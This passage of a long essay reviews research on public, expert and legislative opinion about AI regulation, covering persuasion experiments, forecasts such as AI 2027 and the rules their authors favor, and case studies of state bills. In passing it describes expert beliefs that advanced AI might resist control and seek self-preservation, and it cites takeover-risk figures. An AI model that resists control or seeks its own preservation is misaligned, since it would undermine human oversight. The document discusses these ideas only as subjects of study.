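The speeches had less predictable effects on support for specific policies. All three slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, even the optimistic speech, which had made people less likely to want any intervention. If people were choosing policies to fit the forecast, the optimistic and pessimistic speeches should have had different effects. They did for a robot tax, which was more popular after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one, and for innovation tax credits, where support rose 3.3 points after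 the optimistic speech but did not change significantly after the pessimistic one. For the other policies, reading any speech about AI may simply have made the subject seem important enough for politicians to act on.

### Petitions and polarization

Battiston and colleagues also wrote three real Change.org petitions to match the speeches and asked people whether they would sign one. In the group that read no speech, 45% were willing. The optimistic speech lowered willingness by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced speech by 3.5. The pessimistic speech had no significant effect.

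The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is true only of the optimistic and balanced speeches. The optimistic speech mainly reduced signatures for the pessimistic petition, as one would expect if it reassured people. A politician who warned about job losses would not have lost any signatures.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that the speeches reduced polarization, which they measure with an index:

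4 × share choosing the optimistic side × share choosing the pessimistic side

The index is 1 when people divide evenly between the two extremes and 0 when nobody is at one of them. Before reading any speech, participants wrote down what they expected AI to do to jobs. Leaving out those who didn't know, 16% were optimistic and 52% were pessimistic, so the index was 4 × 0.16 × 0.52, or about 0.33. Only 320 people went on to sign a petition on the website. Of these, 12% chose the optimistic petition, 36% the pessimistic one, and more than half the balanced one, so the index was about 0.17.

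This drop overstates the speeches' effect, because the few people who signed could differ from everyone else in many ways, and some had read no speech. The survey answers allow a fairer comparison. Relative to the group that read no speech, the index fell by 0.095 after the balanced speech and 0.037 after the optimistic one, but rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one.

The speeches mostly affected people who had started with a different view. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, while the other two raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. Strong motivated reasoning would have led these people to resist the message. Part of the pattern could also arise because people who already worry about job losses can't become much more likely to mention them.

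But the index doesn't account for party. If half of the signers chose the optimistic petition and half the pessimistic one, the index would be 1 whether all the optimists were Republicans and all the pessimists were Democrats or both parties were evenly split. Battiston and colleagues therefore found that opinion became somewhat less extreme after two of the speeches, but this doesn't show that the parties moved closer together.

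Leaving the politician unnamed helped isolate the effect of the speech's content, but people almost always know who is giving a real speech. The pessimistic text could have come from either Bernie Sanders or Josh Hawley, and a Republican who heard it from Sanders would have a reason to distrust its forecast. The experiments on party leaders suggest that the argument would still have some effect, but the speaker's party could outweigh it.

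Each speech also combined a forecast with a promise. Some of the 6.7-point increase may have come from people who liked the promise to protect workers, whatever they thought of the forecast. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, designed a trial that leaves out the politician. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three educational videos, on technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics topic, and then measure support for AI regulation. Data collection was due to end in June 2026, but the registration contains no results yet.

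Any effect of the speeches seems to have faded quickly. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no differences between the groups on intervention or on any specific policy. By then, Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed. This sample was smaller, so they could have missed an effect of two or three points.

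### Frightening and reassuring articles

Longer messages can change beliefs about AI substantially while changing support for regulation much less. In May 2024, researchers ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article of roughly 400 words. One version described better medical care, safer streets and personalized education, and the other described the harm AI could do in the same areas. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

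People then rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life on a scale from 1 to 7. The positive article raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the negative article lowered it by 0.80. The negative article also raised the importance people attached to federal regulation by 0.21 points on another seven-point scale, about a quarter the size of its effect on the first rating. The positive article did not significantly reduce that importance.

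Brodeur and colleagues' texts about AI and the environment had a similarly lopsided effect. Few readers in either experiment may have been near their threshold, but the results don't support a campaigner's hope that one alarming article will win many new supporters for regulation.

Bad news also seems to affect policy views more than good news does. The negative article increased support for regulation, while the positive one did not reduce it, and Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech had more than twice the effect of the optimistic one overall. This may be because people think a modest chance of serious harm justifies oversight. A positive article might then lower their estimate of the danger, but not enough to change their minds about regulation.

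For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The frightening article covered only the risks, while the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them.

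The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant.

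The formula helps explain how a less frightening article could do at least as well. Fear raises p, the chance of harm. Roniger found that the hopeful article did more to convince people that regulation would work, which raises r, the share of the harm that a rule would prevent. Readers also found it more credible than the frightening one. However, the frightening article produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

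Roniger mentions in a comment on her results that Republicans in the survey already thought AI was riskier than Democrats did, but supported regulating it less. Distrust of government could explain this, and it is consistent with either account. If Republicans mainly doubt the federal agency, telling them that AI is more dangerous than they think may be the wrong approach.

Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that her results need proper validation. She also used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles could have caused the effects. She tried to address this by asking people which emotions they had felt. But those emotions were not randomly assigned, and someone already afraid of AI might both feel more fear and want more regulation.

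### Jobs, children or extinction

Campaigners who want stricter AI rules must also choose which danger to emphasize. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do the most to move them to act, for example by adding their name to a petition or getting in touch with an elected official. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

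They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered fifteen questions, each showing four of the eighteen messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A message scored above zero if people picked it as most compelling more often than least compelling, and about zero if they picked it equally often as each. The method avoids a common problem with rating scales, on which many people rate almost everything as important.

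Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and worst or second-worst in most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. This fits the polls in which Republicans were more willing than Democrats to support AI rules on national security, and suggests that the two parties' voters may respond to different dangers even when they want similar safeguards.

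Trippenbach and colleagues think that messages about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of anything similar. Their survey didn't test these explanations. People might consider extinction unlikely, although most respondents in the Politico poll thought it was a real possibility. If people multiplied the chance of a harm by its size, as the formula does, even a small chance of extinction should outweigh a large chance of unemployment, but most people evidently don't respond to messages this way.

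MaxDiff measures only how messages compare with one another, so all eighteen could be persuasive, or none. Existential risk can therefore rank last and still increase support for regulation when it is the only subject of an article, as it did in Roniger's experiment. People are also unreliable judges of what influences them. Cohen's students, for example, followed their party but denied doing so.

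In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. This is another reason for caution about messages on jobs, which may draw attention to AI without creating much demand for a particular law. The researchers work for organizations that want the public to push for action on AI risks, so they have good reason to find out which messages work, but also an interest in showing that mobilization is possible.

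### Watching AI do one's own work

EUI's *What if you see it?* (2025) describes an experiment by the economists and political scientists Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig with about 6,000 workers in 98 occupations in Germany, Italy and the United States. They showed some of the workers a video of ChatGPT performing the most frequent core task in their own occupation, which may teach workers more than reading about it would.

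On average, the video made workers more optimistic about the technology's effects, but a substantial share felt more threatened. Threatened workers became more supportive of regulating technology and redistributing income, while optimistic workers became less supportive. Threatened workers also felt warmer toward "backlash" parties.

This result favors the scenario account over the partisan account, because the video contained no party cue and people's policy views changed in line with what they expected AI to do to them. It also shows how expectations about AI could lead to party loyalty. A worker who starts to like a party because she is afraid of losing her job will look like a partisan in the next poll, even though her fear came before her loyalty.

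Because the researchers randomized only who saw the video, workers who felt threatened by it may already have differed from the optimists in income, confidence or politics, and those differences could account for some of the divergence. The result for redistribution is also uncertain, because Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished version of the same research in which the video affected support for AI regulation and automation taxes but not for traditional redistribution.

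The workers' reactions may explain why an average can be misleading. Suppose two translators watch a video of AI producing a good translation. The first is paid by the word and is delighted because she wants to finish faster, while the second is alarmed because he has just lost a client to the same software. If her support for regulation falls by 10 points and his rises by 10, the average stays the same even though the video changed both their minds. Some of Menon and Zhang's participants could also have reacted in opposite ways, though most people would find a forecast of mass job losses harder to welcome.

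### Why persuasion may leave the partisan gap alone

Research on other political issues suggests that people of different parties usually shift their views in the same direction when they receive the same message. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock uses a series of randomized experiments to argue that nearly everyone moves toward the information they receive, and by about the same amount. He finds that unwelcome information rarely, if ever, makes people cling harder to their views, contrary to a common belief.

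An earlier dissertation, Coppock (2016), drew on 20 survey experiments. People changed their views by small amounts, whatever their ideology or initial beliefs, and in most cases the change lasted at least ten days. Battiston and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. The effects they found were small, did not differ significantly between left and right, and were undetectable after two months.

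If opinion on AI works the same way, a forecast could change many people's minds without changing the partisan gap. In the Annenberg poll, the share of Democrats who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 24 points higher than the share of Republicans. A convincing warning that raised both shares by 5 points would leave that gap at 24 points. A researcher who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that neither party's supporters had responded to the evidence.

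Even if both sides respond equally to a new forecast, the original 24-point gap could have come from years of party cues rather than honest disagreement about AI. A new warning would add to the views people already held. These experiments show whether people can respond to a forecast, which is easier to establish than how they reached their current position.

The workers Anelli and his colleagues studied don't fit the parallel pattern, but Coppock studied messages meant to persuade. A video of ChatGPT at work doesn't argue for a conclusion, so people whose jobs differ, or who see different prospects in the same job, can reasonably draw different lessons from it.

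People's perceptions of AI may matter more than their ideology when they choose between AI regulations. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between hypothetical regulations with varying features. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a much stronger preference for safety over innovation. The researchers also expected people on the left to prefer government regulation to self-regulation by companies, but left and right differed only modestly. The experiment varied the regulations and not the participants' beliefs about AI, so it can't rule out that some people called AI risky because they already wanted it regulated.

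Moving both parties' supporters in the same direction doesn't by itself bring them closer together. In a discussion of Coppock's book, Diana Mutz asks how consensus is possible if everyone moves in the same direction, and James Druckman replies that the original gaps largely remain. Andrew Little adds that the experiments mostly give everyone the same information. Outside the experiments, each party's supporters may hear mostly about the dangers their own politicians emphasize, so they could move further apart on AI rules even if they respond equally well to what they hear.

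## AI experts: whether their forecasts predict the rules they favor

Most voters get their forecasts about AI from politicians, the news or, occasionally, researchers' surveys. AI specialists make their own, so the scenario account should fit them best. Their forecasts differ enough to lead to different policies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists some experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%.

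Two groups have published their forecasts and the rules they favor in enough detail for a reader to follow the reasoning from one to the other, which isn't possible when a forecast is only a percentage.

### Two forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, leads a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 his team published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach "strong AGI" in 2027. By this the team means AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo introduced the story by saying that he and his co-authors were "highly uncertain." One of them, Eli Lifland, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. (A median is the date by which he thought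 the event as likely as not to have happened.)

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a rival forecast the same month in *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because companies need time to build products, reorganize work and find out what they can trust. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

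Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals "speculative," meaning that it may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question. They worry more about people who use AI to gain money or power at others' expense.

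### The rules each group wants

Kokotajlo's team wants governments to slow frontier AI down. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation written as another story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests four ways for the United States to start on its own:

- Stop companies from improving frontier models for a time.
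- Make them spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish.
- Let them use only models at least nine months old to do AI research.
- Have outside assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and forbid any company to exceed a limit.

The team's example of a limit is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. To show where such a number might come from, it supposes that the most dangerous stage of AI development would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be

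1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42

or 42%, close to the team's target. The team admits that this is an enormous risk to permit. The corresponding aviation standard is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

In the threshold formula, these figures imply a p of 0.75 and an r of (0.75 − 0.40) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.47, so the rule would prevent nearly half of the expected harm. Anyone who believed both numbers would accept the rule even at a very high cost.

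Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm whatever its source. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they propose using AI to find security holes in schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biology products more carefully. They reject "nonproliferation," their name for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing developers and banning models that anyone can download.

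### How much of the difference comes from the forecasts

The case for slowing AI development depends heavily on the prediction that AI will start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's team says this is its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. If the prediction is right, regulators can't wait for an accident and then respond, because the first serious one could be irreversible. Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until it approaches strong AGI. Without this prediction, they would have little reason to limit how much computing power companies use for research.

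How much the nine-month rule slows research depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful for research as a new one, so the rule has little effect. If progress is very fast, the older model is much weaker and the rule slows research considerably. The team therefore hopes that people who doubt its forecast of fast progress will accept the rule, since they would expect it to barely slow research. A skeptic could still object to letting auditors inspect what companies do with their models.

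Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends less on their forecast. They concede that if AI were heading toward superintelligence, nonproliferation would seem an appealing and "possibly even a necessary" policy. But they think governments couldn't enforce it for long, because the knowledge is already widespread and training gets cheaper every year. They also think it could backfire, because if a few companies supplied everyone's AI, a flaw in one model would expose everyone who used it. In the formula, their r is low and possibly negative, so a higher p alone wouldn't persuade them to support nonproliferation.

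They also object on political principle. They believe a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they doubt that anyone can quantify the harm of breaking this rule for use in the formula. They reject the calculation's other inputs too. No AI takeover has happened, so its probability can't be estimated from past cases, as an insurer estimates the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes.

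Some of their distrust of government comes from experience. They point to the 1990s, when the US government restricted encryption software to keep it from criminals and investigated a programmer who had released his own. The government later dropped these restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. They fear that each new AI model would bring similar demands for more control over what people may build and publish.

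Kokotajlo's team also worries that the government could abuse its power. It thinks a limit on risk would be the best of its four options if officials ran it well, but warns that they could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company they dislike. A limit on computing power would treat all frontier companies alike. The team looks for a rule that is hard to abuse, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who share the worry, would rather avoid giving the government the power.

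Both groups also worry about concentrated power. Narayanan and Kapoor favor competition and widely available models. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that *AI 2040* would also spread power across more companies and countries, while slowing research. Their forecasts explain much of the remaining difference, because making advanced AI widely available is far more dangerous if the AI might escape control.

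But a person can expect extraordinary AI and still oppose a slowdown. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast but says their policy conclusions may be right. On this view, the more powerful AI becomes, the more important it is for the United States not to slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their weapons. Fear of China raises C enough to cancel out a high p, as it seems to for many of Trump's voters.

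### Where opposite forecasts lead to the same rules

In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years but found none. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk that November, they agreed that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check models during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers better. They also agreed that governments should hire more technical experts and that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems.

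This agreement is compatible with the scenario account. Audits cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, so C is low and even a small p justifies them. But the agreement also makes forecasts a poor guide to experts' positions on the questions now before Congress. Someone who knew only that an expert expected superintelligence by 2030 could guess the expert's view of a pause fairly well, but would learn almost nothing about their view of mandatory audits.

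Other experts have looked for rules that make sense under several forecasts. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded that evidence supported rapid progress toward automating AI research, but that the consequences were less clear. They proposed measures that governments would be unlikely to regret either way. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well later.

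### What happened when the forecasts moved

If forecasts drive policy views, experts who revise their forecasts should sometimes revise their policy views too. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland and a third author, Thomas Larsen, both had medians of 2031. By the time of the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033.

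The forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

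The team published its plans for a slowdown in July and August 2026, after its forecasts had moved earlier, as the scenario account predicts. But it had been working on *AI 2040* for a year, including the months when its forecasts were moving later. That delay of two to four years may also have been too small to change the team's position. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to be disastrous would still want governments to act if they expected it in 2035 rather than 2031, though less urgently.

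Narayanan and Kapoor have become more interested in the possibility that AI will automate AI research. The joint essay quotes their earlier explanation that they didn't discuss it much because obstacles outside the laboratory would keep it from producing superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) wrote that they take the possibility seriously and expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They founded a research organization, STABL, partly to measure how far AI can automate AI research. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected.

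Their policy views have changed much less. They now call resilience the most neglected defense and want it to become central, while treating efforts to make AI share human aims as one part of a broad portfolio. They also criticize people who defend existing institutions against any change. Their policies may never have depended much on the capability forecast, or may depend more on their forecast of how fast people and organizations change, which they haven't revised.

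### Surveys of a wider group

Two small teams can't represent a whole profession, and people who write manifestos probably have unusually consistent views. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. The others included engineers in industry and roughly ten AI safety researchers. About one in ten of the roughly 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those with strong opinions about AI risk may have been more willing to take part.

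The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control and try to preserve itself.

Field then asked when humanity should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The choices ranged from "never" to as fast as possible. The speed respondents preferred was strongly related to how seriously they took the risks. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8.

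The scenario account predicts this, but experts who want AGI later don't necessarily want a law to delay it. A researcher could hope that companies slow down and still expect a federal agency to make things worse. The survey also can't show which belief came first, and an engineer who is excited about building AGI has a motive to believe the off switch will work.

Field suspects that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Sixty-three percent of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of that correlation may arise because people who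 already fear AI are more likely to read about how it might go wrong.

Respondents' views changed little after they read a short text during the survey. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts: three warnings about technology, including an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the later questions, or about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large shift. A short text should also affect specialists less than voters, since many specialists have already heard the arguments.

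### Party, employers and camps

Field did not report his respondents' party or ideology, and there is little such data on AI experts. The two groups' proposals offer some indirect evidence, because neither set fits an American party well. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust licensing, which sounds Republican, but they also want stronger safety nets and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Kokotajlo's team wants the government to control how private companies use their computers, yet Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo testified to a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) announced a bipartisan briefing that Sanders was due to hold with Hinton two weeks before that testimony.

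Experts can be loyal to groups other than political parties. Narayanan and Kapoor describe "entrenched camps" in AI policy. One is an established AI safety coalition, and the other is a coalition of skeptics that formed in 2024 while fighting a California safety bill. A young researcher whose friends, funders and supervisor all belong to one camp could adopt its position on a new bill, much as Paul adopts Trump's, and then find a forecast to justify it.

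Employers could have a similar influence. In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the five-point scale when asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, while respondents in industry averaged 3.57. But people also choose jobs that fit their beliefs, and those who fear an AI catastrophe have a good reason to go into safety research. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported it, so their answers may reflect the views of one social circle.

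### Experts who changed position

Experts who give up money or a job for their beliefs are harder to accuse of following their employers. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though this put millions of dollars of his equity at stake, according to 80,000 Hours. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he says he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak freely. So at least part of what changed was his trust in the company rather than his forecast of what AI could do.

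Jacob Coxon's case fits the scenario account better. Common Dreams reported that he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he no longer thought anyone could develop the technology safely. Resignations are a biased sample, however, because researchers who become less worried about AI can stay in their jobs and seldom make the news.

Sam Altman's change is more public and harder to explain. According to a summary quoted in Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman said at an earlier Senate hearing on AI competitiveness that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. Kokotajlo told the Senate that by September 2026 Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all accepted the need to "pace the frontier." OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also says that democratic processes, rather than any one company, should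 decide the pace of AI.

Altman may have revised his forecast as AI improved. He may also have noticed that voters wanted regulation, or calculated that a rule for every company would hold back his competitors. Kokotajlo proposed a way to check whether the companies are sincere. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. If they cut that share to about 10%, their progress toward automating AI research should visibly slow.

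## Surveys and case studies of state and local lawmakers

State legislators and local officials vote on AI rules, whereas AI experts can recommend a rule without having to get it passed. Lawmakers' votes and testimony are on record, so researchers can compare what they say about AI in general with what they do when a particular bill comes up.

### What state legislators wanted before ChatGPT

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI bills in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. Offices in 44 states took part, 129 in total, for a response rate of about 2%.

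Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on general questions. Sixty-five percent of respondents preferred to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost everyone (96%) wanted AI to be managed carefully, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans saw its social and ethical risks as a major concern.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed much more about how to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans wanted the government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own expertise in AI.

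Some legislators who said they wanted to start regulating evidently meant something quite mild. If Republicans were as likely as the whole sample to want to start regulating now, at least 27% of them (65 − 38) wanted regulation now but not formal regulation.

Democrats were far more likely to think the risks of AI outweighed the benefits in policing (51% to 18%) and autonomous weapons (65% to 29%). The parties differed little on self-driving cars (28% to 31%) and on recommendations of products, news and social media posts (53% to 48%).

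Old disagreements about the police and the military probably explain most of this, but the wording may have widened the gap on policing. The policing question mentioned that civil rights groups and some researchers thought predictive policing increased arrests in minority neighborhoods. A conservative who distrusts civil rights groups could have taken that as a sign of where their party stands. The question about self-driving cars mentioned malfunctions and hacking but named no group.

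Jacobson and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that can account for answers to many questions. They analyzed answers from the 91 legislators who had answered all twelve of the questions they chose. The most important dimension ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics. It explained 54% of the variation in answers and had little to do with party. A separate dimension that reflected party explained 21%.

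The sample is too small to show that the parties agreed on anything. It contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so on a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, the smallest gap that the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(0.25/43 + 0.25/84) ≈ 0.26

or 26 points. A real gap of 15 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The large gaps on formal regulation and government expertise are more trustworthy, although legislators who cared about AI may have been more willing to reply.

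### Bills in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

For the case studies, Jacobson and colleagues started with 19 AI measures that states enacted from 2019 to 2022. Most set up study groups, promoted the industry or helped the state prepare for later regulation. The researchers chose measures that imposed rules because they expected regulation to be a hard test of cooperation between the parties.

Idaho's 2019 bill dealt with pretrial risk assessment software, which estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. The original version would have required proof that the software was free of bias. In a House committee, supporters argued that these tools could let racial bias into the courts. Representative Hartgen replied that the systems didn't consider race or nationality. A spokesman for the state's criminal defense lawyers opposed the bill for a different reason. He thought the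 existing bail system was the real injustice and that the bill would make it harder to replace.

The bill's Republican sponsor, Chaney, then changed his argument. He stressed that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. After the committee narrowly approved the bill, he offered to amend it to focus on transparency. The final version dropped the requirement to prove fairness and opened the documents behind the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's heavily Republican legislature passed it unanimously.

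Chaney had an ally in Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade association for companies that insure bail. Clayton helped draft the bill and testified for it. These companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the software could lead courts to do that more often. So in this case, Republicans who listened to business heard an argument for regulating AI.

Illinois lawmakers also agreed at first. In 2019, both parties supported a bill that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. Chamber of Commerce representatives registered their support. Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notification might help employers justify using the software while doing nothing about racial discrimination.

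Two years later, legislators took up an amendment for companies that rely only on AI to decide whom to interview in person. It required them to report to the state the race and ethnicity of their applicants, interviewees and new employees. Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water," since companies would pay no fee and need no certification. Other legislators thought the reports would burden small businesses, and a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted no.

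In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. It required insurers to test their systems for discrimination and report the results, but provided no enforcement. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. Legislators argued about how much racial discrimination there was in insurance, whether AI contributed to it, and whether the market or the government should deal with it.

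The next year, Colorado passed a tougher law on facial recognition with the help of some Republicans, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill. The law paused new purchases of the technology by police and public schools and set up a group to develop permanent rules. Six academics testified in favor. The only witnesses against it came from a security industry association and Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. An association of police chiefs also favored a pause until there were rules and reliable guidance for officers.

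### Why agreement broke down

The parties were most divided in debates that centered on race. The sponsor of Idaho's bill got a unanimous vote after he stopped talking about bias, and in Colorado's debate on facial recognition, racial discrimination was only one of several concerns. Legislators had argued about discrimination long before they argued about AI, so most of them already had a position on it.

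A rule's strength seems to matter less consistently. Some Illinois Republicans accepted notification but not reporting, which fits the survey. But Colorado Republicans united against an insurance law without enforcement and then split over a halt to police purchases.

Whom the rule restricts may matter more. The facial recognition law limited police departments and public schools, while the insurance law imposed duties on private companies. A conservative who wants the government to leave businesses alone may also want to limit what the government can do to citizens. They could vote against the insurance law and for the facial recognition law without changing principles or being told how to vote.

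The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. When the survey asked which groups policymakers should listen to, Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions about AI, both parties ranked academics second on average. In the insurance debate, Republicans heard from a united industry and no academics. But witnesses choose which hearings to attend, and academics may avoid debates that are already partisan.

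Jacobson and colleagues also use the term "subsystem shopping" for the strategy of attaching an issue to whichever policy field offers the best chance of success. Political scientists call a field such as criminal justice or education a "policy subsystem." It includes the people who regularly work on a subject, the way they describe its problems and the solutions they favor. AI doesn't clearly belong to any existing subsystem, so a bill's sponsor has some choice. Venue shopping, an older idea, means choosing an institution, such as a court or an agency, that is likely to give a favorable decision.

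In Idaho, supporters tried to shift the debate over the bill away from criminal justice, where the parties had long-standing positions. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The testimony interested legislators who had opposed the bill. Chaney held up his phone and warned about people becoming numb to technology. By then the debate was partly about whether a government should rely on software that nobody could inspect, which worries people in both parties.

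The researchers interpret Colorado's facial recognition law the same way, because it covered schools as well as police. The evidence for a deliberate strategy is weaker in Colorado. The sponsors may have included schools simply because they were worried about the technology's use in schools.

Some of the early agreement may not have been real. Jacobson and colleagues call it a possible "pseudo-consensus," in which Republicans accept a light rule to head off a stricter one, while Democrats accept it as a step toward one. Illinois fits this description fairly well. Both sides could vote for notification in 2019 because the bill left open what should come next.

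The bills differed in subject, strength, witnesses and policy field, so the case studies can't show which difference mattered most. Studying only enacted laws also hides some conflict. A party-line bill can pass where one party controls the legislature, as Democrats did in Colorado. In a divided legislature, the same disagreement would probably have defeated the insurance bill and kept it out of the study.

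### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

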